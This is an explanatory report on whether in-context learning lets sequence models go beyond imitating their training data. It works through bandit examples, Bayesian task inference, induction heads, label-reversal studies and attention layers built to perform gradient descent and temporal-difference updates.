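# Whether in-context learning lets sequence models acquire general behaviour beyond imitation

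## What imitation, control and learning from context mean

A sequence model is a computer program that predicts the next element of a sequence from the elements before it. The elements may be pieces of words, as in the language models behind chatbots, or the observations and actions of a robot or a game player. Developers train these models on recordings of what people or other programs wrote and did. After training, a model can still adapt its behaviour to a task in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. They disagree about whether the model is learning to pursue a goal or only getting better at choosing what to copy from the recordings. Part of the disagreement arises because authors use the terms "imitation", "control" and "learning from context" differently.

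### Predicting the next element

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far, which are called its context. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. The model's own output therefore becomes part of its context, which matters a good deal when the output consists of actions.

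The model's predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network (billions of them, in a large model). During pretraining, the model predicts each successive token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

In-context learning happens without changing the model's weights. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, in which a prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". A model that continues with "au revoir" has picked up the task from two examples. An instruction can also convey the task, as can a line saying that a masterful French translator is about to speak. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever the model learned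 this way is lost when the conversation ends.

Lampinen and colleagues describe two nested loops. The outer loop is training, which runs over many documents and changes the model's weights. The inner loop is adaptation within one document, which does not change the weights. They count as in-context learning any case where earlier context non-trivially lowers the loss (a measure of how bad the predictions are) on what comes later. Their minimal case is a memory task, in which a model reads an item and reproduces it after a delay. Working out which noun a pronoun refers to also qualifies. This broad definition is a reasonable way to see how the ability might grow out of ordinary language, but it means that calling a model an in-context learner claims little about it. A model that only repeats what it has read meets the definition, though nobody would say that it pursues a goal.

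### Copying actions and earning reward

This report describes goals using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A reward is a number that follows an action and measures how well things went. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is the record of observations, actions and any rewards as a policy acts over time. The return is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory, possibly with later rewards discounted.

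The simplest way to get a policy is to copy one. Somebody records a demonstrator, who may be a person or another program, and trains the model to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. This is behaviour cloning. Papers that combine cloning with reinforcement learning, such as *Score-Based Diffusion Policy Compatible with Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Transport* (2025), write its loss as

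$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of recordings, $s$ a situation in it, $a$ the action the demonstrator took there, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded action. The control objective is instead to maximise the expected return,

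$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory that the policy itself produces, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The cloning loss $L$ is lower when the model puts more probability on what the demonstrator did, whether it turned out well or badly. As *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) sets out, reducing this loss amounts to reducing a standard measure of the distance between the demonstrator's policy and the model's, so an exact copy scores best and an improvement on the demonstrator scores worse. The control objective $J$ scores the model on the results of its actions, including actions that nobody demonstrated. $L$ is also averaged over the situations the demonstrator got into, while $J$ is averaged over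 those the model gets itself into.

When people care about $J$ but train on $L$, it is often because rewards are missing. In imitation learning the reward signal is "often either unavailable or unused", according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). Copying also works well enough if the demonstrator is good, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) drop that assumption in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Their demonstrator can be any policy, and they measure success by how far the copy's return falls short of the demonstrator's, so a perfect copy has no shortfall even if the demonstrator is mediocre.

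Foster and colleagues also note that language modelling can be studied as imitation learning, with the context as the situation and the next token as the action. When a language model runs as an agent, meaning that it can call other programs, the tokens it can produce include commands such as a web search. Generalist agents, single models trained to act in many different tasks, extend the idea to games and robots. DeepMind's Gato was an early example. But today's chatbots are not trained by imitation alone. Jurafsky and Martin list four stages of training. The first two, pretraining and instruction tuning, consist of predicting recorded tokens. The third uses human preferences as something like rewards, and the fourth uses automatically checked answers in the same way. If such a model adapts well to its context, one cannot tell from its behaviour alone which training stage is responsible.

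### A bandit with five arms

We can calculate the difference between the two objectives in a small example. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a multi-armed bandit, which is a row of slot-machine levers, or arms, with unknown payouts. The player has to find out which arm is worth pulling. In this example there are five arms. One, chosen at random, pays 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing, and the player isn't told which arm it is. Each of the other four pays 1 with probability 0.25. An expert knows which arm is best but makes mistakes, pulling the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

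A player who pulls the best arm with probability $q$ earns on average

$$0.75\,q + 0.25\,(1-q) = 0.25 + 0.5\,q$$

per pull. Random play has $q = 0.2$ and earns 0.35. The expert, and any perfect copy of the expert, has $q = 0.6$ and earns 0.55. Optimal play has $q = 1$ and earns 0.75. Over twenty pulls, the length of run that Ortega and colleagues show, that comes to 7, 11 and 15 rewards.

The same players rank differently under the cloning loss. The table gives both scores, using natural logarithms for the loss. Each player spreads its remaining pulls evenly over the four worse arms.

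| Player | Probability of the best arm | Average cloning loss (lower is better) | Average reward per pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.35 |
| Perfect copy of the expert | 0.60 | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| Nearly optimal play | 0.95 | 1.78 | 0.725 |
| Optimal play | 1.00 | infinite | 0.75 |

Nearly optimal play earns about twice as much as random play but predicts the expert less well. Optimal play predicts the expert worst, because it gives probability zero to arms that the expert pulls 40% of the time. Up to $q = 0.6$, increasing $q$ improves both prediction and reward, so training on either would improve both. Beyond that point, increasing $q$ still raises reward but makes prediction worse.

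The levels of 0.55 and 0.75 are for players who already know the best arm. A model facing a new bandit can't tell the five arms apart, so its first pull earns 0.35 on average however it chooses. To earn more, it has to use information from its context. A model trained on the expert's recordings could try to do this by choosing its own pulls from its predictions, but this can lead to what Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion, where the model treats its own pulls as evidence about which arm is best.

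### Four meanings of "beyond imitation"

People who report that a model went beyond imitation may have any of four things in mind.

The model may act more reliably than its demonstrator. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word for a generative model that surpasses the experts who produced its data. When the data come from several sources, the model meets the formal definition if its average reward on the test inputs exceeds that of the best single expert. Suppose a model has watched the expert at one machine for a few hundred pulls. If it now always takes the expert's most frequent action, instead of drawing from all five in the expert's proportions, it pulls the best arm every time and earns 0.75. It avoids the expert's slips without using any information about rewards.

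Picking the right demonstrated behaviour for a new task is a different achievement. The bandit recordings contain five habits, one for each possible best arm, and the model must work out which one fits a new machine. If it succeeds and then plays as the expert would, it reaches 0.55 and stays there. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a related case called skill selection, in which a model trained on many specialists answers legal questions as a lawyer would and questions about codes as a cryptographer would. Such a model can beat each of its sources across the whole range of questions even if every answer it gives is one that some source would have given.

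A model can also improve from its own rewards on a held-out task, one that the developers kept out of training. Suppose the recordings cover only machines on which one of the first four arms is best. On the test machine the fifth arm is best, so no recorded habit fits. A player that notices the fifth arm paying out and goes back to it more often is learning from reward. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use "in-context improvement" for performance that rises as task-related context accumulates. Such a rise is necessary but not enough to show learning from reward, because something in the context other than the rewards might cause it. One can check by changing only the rewards in the context.

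The most ambitious meaning of "beyond imitation" is behaviour that no demonstrator showed. The expert in the bandit knows the best arm from the start, and its choices don't depend on earlier rewards. So no recording shows anyone trying each arm, keeping track of the rewards and settling on the best one. If a model trained only on those recordings played this way, it would have found a strategy that is missing from its data. The same play would count as imitation if the recordings had shown a beginner learning by trial and error. What Abreu and colleagues call skill generalisation is a borderline case. The model combines a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another, which gives a new answer that neither expert could have reached, using only facts the experts already knew.

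More than one of these could produce the same score. An average near 0.75 could come from a model that imitates the expert but smooths out its errors, or from one that a learned which arm was best from the payouts. Only the second would still do well if the next machine's payouts contradicted the recordings. The later sections therefore specify which of the four meanings each result supports.

### Adapting in context and adapting the weights

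A model can improve from experience by two routes. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey, put them next to each other. With weight updates, a training algorithm takes the recent trajectories, computes in which direction the weights should move to lower some loss, and replaces the old weights $\theta$ with new ones:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\tau_{1:k}),$$

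where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. With adaptation in context, $\theta$ never changes. The policy takes the form $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, C)$, with $o$ the current observation and $C$ the context, and it behaves differently only because $C$ has grown.

In the bandit, each arm starts with a 0.20 chance of being the best. If arm 3 pays on the first pull, Bayes' rule raises its chance to 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. If it pays nothing, its chance drops to about 0.08. A model adapts in context if its next choice reflects this shift simply because the record of the pull is in its input. When the context is cleared, the model starts again from 0.20, which is right if the next machine is a new one. A weight update made from the same pull would persist, which helps when a lesson holds everywhere, but here it would lead the model to favour arm 3 even on machines where that arm is a poor choice.

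Whether a model learns from its context is a separate matter from its training objective. Moeini and colleagues divide models that adapt in context into those pretrained with supervised learning, mostly using the log-likelihood loss of behaviour cloning, and those pretrained with reinforcement learning. A model trained purely by imitation may therefore still learn from its context, and training on rewards does not guarantee that a model will. The phrase "in-context reinforcement learning" also has more than one meaning. Moeini and colleagues define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include imitation, so a model copying a demonstration in its prompt could qualify. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, use the phrase for a fixed language model whose context fills up with past attempts and their rewards, and then ask whether the rewards have any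 effect. The narrower sense, in which the return must improve because of rewards and outcomes in the context, is the relevant one for judging whether a model has gone beyond copying.

Success on held-out tasks does not establish learning from context, as Run and Ding argue. A model with a fixed bias towards arm 5 would do well on a held-out bandit task where arm 5 is best, without learning anything from that task. Their test is to hold the observation constant and change the context. For example, the model is given a record in which arm 2 was repeatedly rewarded, then one in which arm 4 was, to check whether its choices change. The choices must shift towards the rewarded arm, since a large change could also be in the wrong direction.

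## In-context learning as recognising a task already known

According to one account of in-context learning, a model learns many tasks during pretraining, and the examples in a prompt only help it identify which one to perform, without teaching it anything new. If so, the model adapts to its context by choosing what to copy, and pretraining determines what it can do in response to a prompt.

### Inferring the task from the examples

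Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalise this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the fact that documents tend to stay coherent. A short biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so inferring that a text is a biography helps a model predict the next words and lowers its loss during pretraining. Xie and colleagues call this kind of hidden property a concept. When a prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the language model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. No real biography reads like this prompt, but its lines share a pattern with biographies.

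In symbols, with $C$ for the context, $y$ for the next output and $k$ for a task,

$$p(y \mid C) = \sum_k p(y \mid k, C)\; p(k \mid C), \qquad p(k \mid C) \propto p(k)\, p(C \mid k).$$

The model's prediction is a weighted average of what it would predict under each task. Each task's weight is its posterior probability, which is proportional to how common the task was in pretraining, $p(k)$, multiplied by how likely the context is under that task, $p(C \mid k)$.

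Suppose a model was trained on film reviews labelled in two ways. In 90% of cases "positive" meant a good review, and in the other 10% the writers had swapped the two labels. The prompt contains three reviews with swapped labels. Such an example has probability 0.2 under the ordinary task (people make mistakes) and 0.8 under the swapped task, so each one multiplies the odds of the swapped task by four. The odds start at 1 to 9, so the probability of the swapped task rises from 0.10 to 0.31 after one example, 0.64 after two and 0.88 after three. The model's probability for a swapped label on the next review rises from 0.26 with no examples to 0.73 after all three.

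Recognising a rare task takes few examples. If only one case in 10,000 had swapped labels, seven examples with swapped labels would make the swapped task the more likely one. But if a task's prior probability is exactly zero, it stays zero however many examples the prompt contains.

Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the right concept was among those in pretraining, and that the examples distinguish it from every other concept by more than the error introduced by the prompt's unnatural format. To test the theory, they generated a small artificial corpus of 1,000 documents from five concepts, each with its own rules for which symbol tends to follow which. Models trained on it were more accurate when prompts contained more and longer examples. Extra examples didn't help when the corpus had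 only one concept. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, as the theory predicts, but five training concepts is very few, and the result might not hold for thousands.

Real models are at best roughly Bayesian. In the film-review example, the order of the examples makes no difference to a Bayesian learner, since the same factors get multiplied either way. Yet Xie and colleagues found that reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in place of expert judgement, cites evidence that language models also violate the martingale property, under which a Bayesian learner's forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction as it reads more data of the same kind.

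### Induction heads

The formula describes a model's predictions but not how a network could compute them. The best-known candidate mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "cat" and makes the model more likely to predict "sat" again.

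1. A head in an earlier layer writes into each position which token came just before it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" preceded it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for positions that carry "cat" as their preceding token, and finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies what it found, which raises the probability that the next token is "sat".

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it jumped to about 0.4, where it stayed. At that gap, the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change also made the models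 worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" has already followed "Mrs" twice.

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also tested the link by altering the models. Ordinary one-layer transformers can't form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence, and these models never learned much in context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could carry out the mechanism, one-layer models improved too. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers didn't remove heads from their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational.

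Later work partly fills this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Other heads also contribute, including some that produce a function vector, an internal summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that these heads are distinct from induction heads, though correlated with them.

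Induction heads don't fit the recognition account well. They apply a general procedure even to random tokens that never occurred together in training, so they don't select from a stored list of tasks. However, this procedure is almost pure copying.

### Random labels and swapped labels

If examples only identify a familiar task, whether their answers are correct shouldn't matter much, as long as the prompt gives other clues. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this with six language models of up to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets. They gave the models 16 examples and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels. Performance dropped by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still did better than with no examples.

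Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example sentences with text from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly supply the type of text, the possible answers and the format. They write that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning is taken strictly to mean picking up the link between inputs and labels. They also note exceptions to the averages, such as one model's drop of nearly 14 points with random labels on a financial dataset.

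Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can follow a new rule, because they contain no rule. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels consistently and scored the answers against the original ones, so a model that follows the prompt should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with all labels reversed. Small models barely changed, and the GPT-3 models fell to chance but not below it. When "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual label names, large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost a lot. Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better with "foo" and "bar", but the tuned versions never dropped below chance on reversed labels, while an untuned one went as low as 31%.

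The two results are compatible, as the film reviews show. Each swapped label multiplies the odds of the swapped task by four, and each ordinary label divides them by four. An equal number of each leaves the odds at 1 to 9, so the model keeps labelling reviews in the usual way and switches only if the labels are consistently swapped.

Later studies disagree about whether learning reversed labels depends on model size. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested could learn reversed labels on the tasks in question, including some with under 1.5 billion parameters. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models can't. Their answers matched the reversed labels about 52% of the time on two sets of film reviews, which is close to chance. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this is not evidence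 either way, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible with two labels.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) provides the most direct support for the Bayesian reading. A model of belief updating predicted how much probability a language model gave to reversed labels, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. The language model needed many more examples to reverse labels than to adopt a persona, as one would expect if reversed labelling has a very low prior. But a good fit to Bayes' rule doesn't show that the language model had encountered reversed labelling before. It could have built the task from a distinction it already knew and label names from the prompt.

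### How varied training produces general learning

Researchers can't easily check which tasks were in a language model's pretraining data. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, avoided this problem by creating their own tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied all the images by one random matrix, which scrambles every image in the same way, and shuffled which label goes with which digit. A transformer then read a series of scrambled images with their labels and predicted the label of the next image. The researchers varied the number of training tasks and measured how much predictions improved from the start of a series to its end.

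When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them all and did as well on the first image as on the last. When trained on more, it improved as it saw more images, but only on tasks from its training, so it was identifying which known task it had been given. It also improved on new tasks when it was large enough and trained on at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks.

After 99 examples, the transformer labelled the next image correctly 73.7% of the time on new scramblings of MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images that was not used in its training, it reached 62.2%, where guessing would give 10%. A network trained on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent, one at a time, reached 70.3% and 50.8% respectively. The transformer also scored 100% on a dataset of random inputs paired with labels, which it could not have remembered from earlier tasks. It labelled only 19.4% of colour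 photographs correctly. The amount of memory a network had available while reading predicted its success better than its number of weights did.

Here a model trained only to predict recorded labels clearly learned something that wasn't in its training data, namely a way of learning from labelled examples. One proposal is that such networks carry out something like gradient descent as they compute an answer.

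Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe identifying a task and learning a new one as the same Bayesian calculation with different priors. A "memorising" predictor puts all its prior probability on the tasks from training. A "generalising" predictor spreads it over every task that the source of those tasks could have produced. (Kirsch and colleagues would call the memorising predictor task identification, since it does adapt to its context.)

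Suppose that in all the recordings of the five-armed bandit one of the first four arms was best, and the context now shows the expert at a machine where the fifth is best. In twenty pulls the expert chooses arm 5 twelve times and each other arm twice. A memorising predictor has learned four habits, and under each of them the expert pulls arm 5 by mistake with probability 0.1. The twelve pulls therefore don't favour any habit over the others, and the predictor still gives arm 5 a probability of 0.10. A generalising predictor that allows for any set of proportions adds one to each arm's count and divides by the new total, which gives arm 5 a probability of $13/25 = 0.52$.

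Memorising the training tasks gives lower loss on them than generalising does, so it is odd that training ever produces generalisation, and sometimes the generalisation doesn't last. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising more tasks requires a more complex solution, and training favours simple solutions until there are enough data to outweigh that preference. With a middling number of tasks, a transformer first generalises and later switches to memorising. The time before this switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Their calculation, with three fitted constants, predicts the outputs of transformers almost perfectly in three artificial settings without using the transformers' weights.

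Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated from a limited number of rule sets, with each symbol depending on the one before it. When the network generalised, it used an induction head to count what had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. When it memorised, a different circuit combined evidence from the whole sequence to identify the rule set, and later parts of the network used the result to retrieve stored probabilities. Below a certain number of rule sets, the network went on to memorise without reaching the best generalising strategy. Between that number and a second, higher one, generalisation appeared and then faded. Above the second number, the network seemed to generalise indefinitely, apparently because it had no room to store all the rule sets.

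Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, doubt that explaining the fading requires competing circuits. In linear regression, where each task is a different linear rule, they show that the generalising solution is approximately the memorising solution without its more complicated terms. The simple terms depend on the average and spread of the training tasks, while the complicated ones encode details specific to those tasks. On this account, generalisation is a form of underfitting, because models learn the simple terms first.

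The number of tasks therefore matters less than how they are distributed. In a three-dimensional version of the problem, four carefully chosen tasks were enough for near-perfect generalisation, and the model hadn't begun to memorise after a billion training samples. When Turnbull and Simon removed one statistical irregularity from a set of 256 tasks, 12-layer transformers trained on them also kept generalising throughout training. The theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and none of these experiments used natural language. The experiments show that prediction training can produce either strategy, but not which one a large language model uses for a given prompt.

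### New behaviour from familiar parts

Taken literally, the formula rules out any task with a prior of zero, but it doesn't require a model to store each task separately. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might separate what a text is about from operations such as copying or reordering. A model that had learned 20 subjects and 20 operations could then handle 400 combinations, most of which it might never have seen. The "foo" and "bar" results fit this idea well, since the model already knew how good reviews differ from bad ones and only had to learn the new labels. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence of a suitable mechanism, describing "symbolic induction heads" that contribute to in-context learning of relations between items.

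Lampinen and colleagues think the usual experiments, which give models lists of inputs and labels, are too narrow to show what models can do with context. Language models also improve when a prompt explains why its answers are right, and sometimes when it lists problems without solutions. They can continue a series of numbers that combines a steady trend with seasonal swings. When one context contains several related tasks, they learn the later ones faster. Lampinen and colleagues propose examining generalisation in what a model learns, how the context conveys it, and how the model applies it. For example, a model might learn a familiar kind of rule from an unfamiliar kind of explanation, or apply a rule in a new domain.

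The Fashion-MNIST test by Kirsch and colleagues is a good reason not to treat recognition and learning as mutually exclusive. Their transformer was familiar with this kind of problem, in which labelled examples are followed by a query, but the link between images and labels was new to it. Whether it recognised a task or learned one depends on how broadly one defines a task.

A model can handle the fifth arm of the bandit by recombination if it has learned separately that the expert always has one favourite arm and that any arm could be the favourite. After the same twenty pulls, the odds that arm 5 is the favourite rather than any particular other arm are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, to 1. The model gives arm 5 a probability of 0.60. If it draws its next pull from that prediction, it earns 0.55 on average, against 0.51 for the predictor that only counts and 0.30 for the one with four stored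 habits, which does worse than random play. The model then reproduces a habit that was absent from its training data, but it also reproduces the expert's 40% of slips, because its calculation does not use the payouts.

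## Learning rules carried out inside a forward pass

A language model computes each prediction in one forward pass, sending the input through its layers in order while its weights stay fixed. According to the recognition account, this computation identifies which familiar task the context belongs to. According to a rival account, the layers carry out a learning algorithm, fitting a small model to the examples in the context and then using it to answer. This small model consists only of numbers passed between layers.

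Discussions of whether transformers carry out learning rules inside a forward pass often mix up three claims. The first is that a transformer can represent a learning rule, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry the rule out. The second is that training finds such a setting. The third and strongest is that deployed language models, which learned from ordinary text, work this way. A hand-built set of weights can prove the first claim, but supporting either of the others requires examining a trained network.

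### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose the context holds two examples, input 1 with output 2 and input 2 with output 4, and the model must predict the output for input 3. The small model multiplies the input by a single number $w$, which starts at 0. Gradient descent moves $w$ in the direction that lowers the squared error on the examples. With step size $\eta$, one step is

$$w' = w + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w x_i)\,x_i.$$

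With $\eta = 0.1$, the new value is $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1.0$, so the prediction at input 3 is 3.0. One step has moved the prediction halfway from 0 to the correct answer, 6.

An attention layer can get the same number without computing $w$. Each position in the context supplies two vectors, a key and a value, and the position making the prediction supplies a third, the query. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. Standard attention first passes the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention leaves softmax out. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, chose the weights of a linear attention layer so that each example's input serves as its key and its output as its value.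 With input 3 as the query and the result scaled by 0.1, the layer computes

$$0.1 \times \big[\,2 \times (1 \times 3) + 4 \times (2 \times 3)\,\big] = 3.0.$$

The two routes agree because they add up the same products in a different order. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples instead of summing it, so their version needs a step size of 0.2 to give 3.0 here.)

The layer also subtracts its new predictions from the recorded outputs, which turns 2 and 4 into 1 and 2. Each further layer of the same kind takes another step of gradient descent on these remainders, so a second layer raises the prediction to 4.5 and a third raises it to 5.25.

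### What training finds on regression problems

To test whether training would find this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated linear problems with ten input variables and ten examples each. No problem appeared twice, so memorizing them would not have helped. After a correction for scale, the learned weights matched the hand-built ones closely enough that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. This is better evidence than equal accuracy on familiar problems, which two quite different algorithms could share. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step gives the lowest possible training loss for a single layer of this type.

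Networks with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. When the researchers gave the network inputs and outputs as separate tokens, which is closer to how text works, two layers achieved what one gradient step does, apparently because the first layer copied each output next to its input. An induction head begins with a similar copying step.

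Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained standard softmax transformers on problems with eight input variables. The algorithm that best described the networks depended on their depth. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was not very close. Networks with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, which fits the examples while penalising large weights. Networks with eight or more layers matched least squares, which finds the best fit exactly. The researchers also built weights by hand for gradient descent and ridge regression, but these constructions needed several layers for each step.

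When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs, their network's predictions matched those of the best possible Bayesian predictor. A network could reach the Bayesian answer by running a learning algorithm, so the two accounts of in-context learning overlap. To study the network's intermediate steps, the researchers trained probes, which are small networks that predict a given quantity from a larger network's internal activity. Around layer 12 of 16, the probes recovered the weights of the small model fitted to the examples in the prompt. The network therefore contained this information, but a probe cannot show that later layers used it.

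### Temporal-difference learning from the context

Regression is still prediction. For a forward pass to carry out reinforcement learning, it has to use rewards, including rewards that arrive long after the action that earned them. Temporal-difference (TD) learning handles the delay with a value function, an estimate of the return to be expected from each situation under a given policy. Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of numbers describing situation $s$, and let the estimated value be $w \cdot \phi(s)$. The update is

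$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, w\cdot\phi(s_{t+1}) - w\cdot\phi(s_t), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha \sum_t \delta_t\,\phi(s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The TD error $\delta_t$ is positive when a step turned out better than the old estimate implied, counting both the reward and the estimated value of the next situation.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues showed in 2024 how linear attention layers can apply this rule, and *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the weights. Each column of the context holds one transition: the features of the situation, the discounted features of the next one, and the reward. Each layer replaces the reward entry with the current TD error, much as the regression layer replaced outputs with remainders.

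For example, suppose the context records a move from situation A to situation B with no reward, then a move from B to the end with a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and both values starting at 0, the layers produce these estimates:

| Layers applied | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After one layer, the reward has changed only B's value. The second layer then uses B's new value to update A's. If ten distinct situations led up to the reward, the first would keep a value of 0 until the tenth layer.

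A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, built a single linear attention layer that outputs the updated $w$, appends it to the context and runs again. They proved that each generated step performs exactly one more TD update. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on how much experience the context contains.

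All of these constructions leave out softmax, which ordinary transformers use. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a hand-built layer with two attention heads, one for the value of the current situation and one for the value of the next. The layer computes a modified TD update in which softmax determines how much each recorded error affects the value estimate for a given situation. With 15 such layers and one fixed set of weights, the estimates improved on average across 300 random problems as the context grew.

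Their proof that the estimates converge needs a strong condition, that each situation directs most of its attention to earlier occurrences of itself (more than 95% with a discount factor of 0.9). They also proved that the hand-built weights reach the lowest possible training loss as first the context and then the number of layers grows without limit. Other weights might reach it too, so the proof doesn't show which weights training finds. To test that, they trained a three-layer network, with the same weights in every layer, on 3,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem. The loss measured how consistent the value estimates were, and no training target contained the hand-built update. The learned weights came to resemble the hand-built ones, although the researchers had fixed some entries in advance and showed the checkpoint where the resemblance was greatest.

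### Evaluating a policy, improving it and exploring

The TD results above all concern policy evaluation, estimating how well a given policy does. In the five-armed bandit, a perfect evaluation of the expert gives 0.55 per pull, but a player can't tell from that number which arm to pull instead. To improve on the expert, the player needs a separate value for each arm and a rule for choosing an arm based on those values.

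SARSA, named for the sequence it uses (state, action, reward, state, action), is a standard algorithm that does this. It applies the TD update to pairs of states and actions, and the policy then favours actions with high estimates. Actor-critic methods keep two sets of weights. The critic estimates values, and the actor sets the probability of each action, raising it for actions that led to positive TD errors.

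*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) gives weights that make one linear attention layer perform a SARSA update, and other weights that make it perform an actor-critic update. Liang and Lai also trained such layers to reproduce the updates that the ordinary algorithms would make. They proved that training converges exponentially fast to a correct setting of the weights if the weights start close enough to one and the training problems are varied enough. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps.

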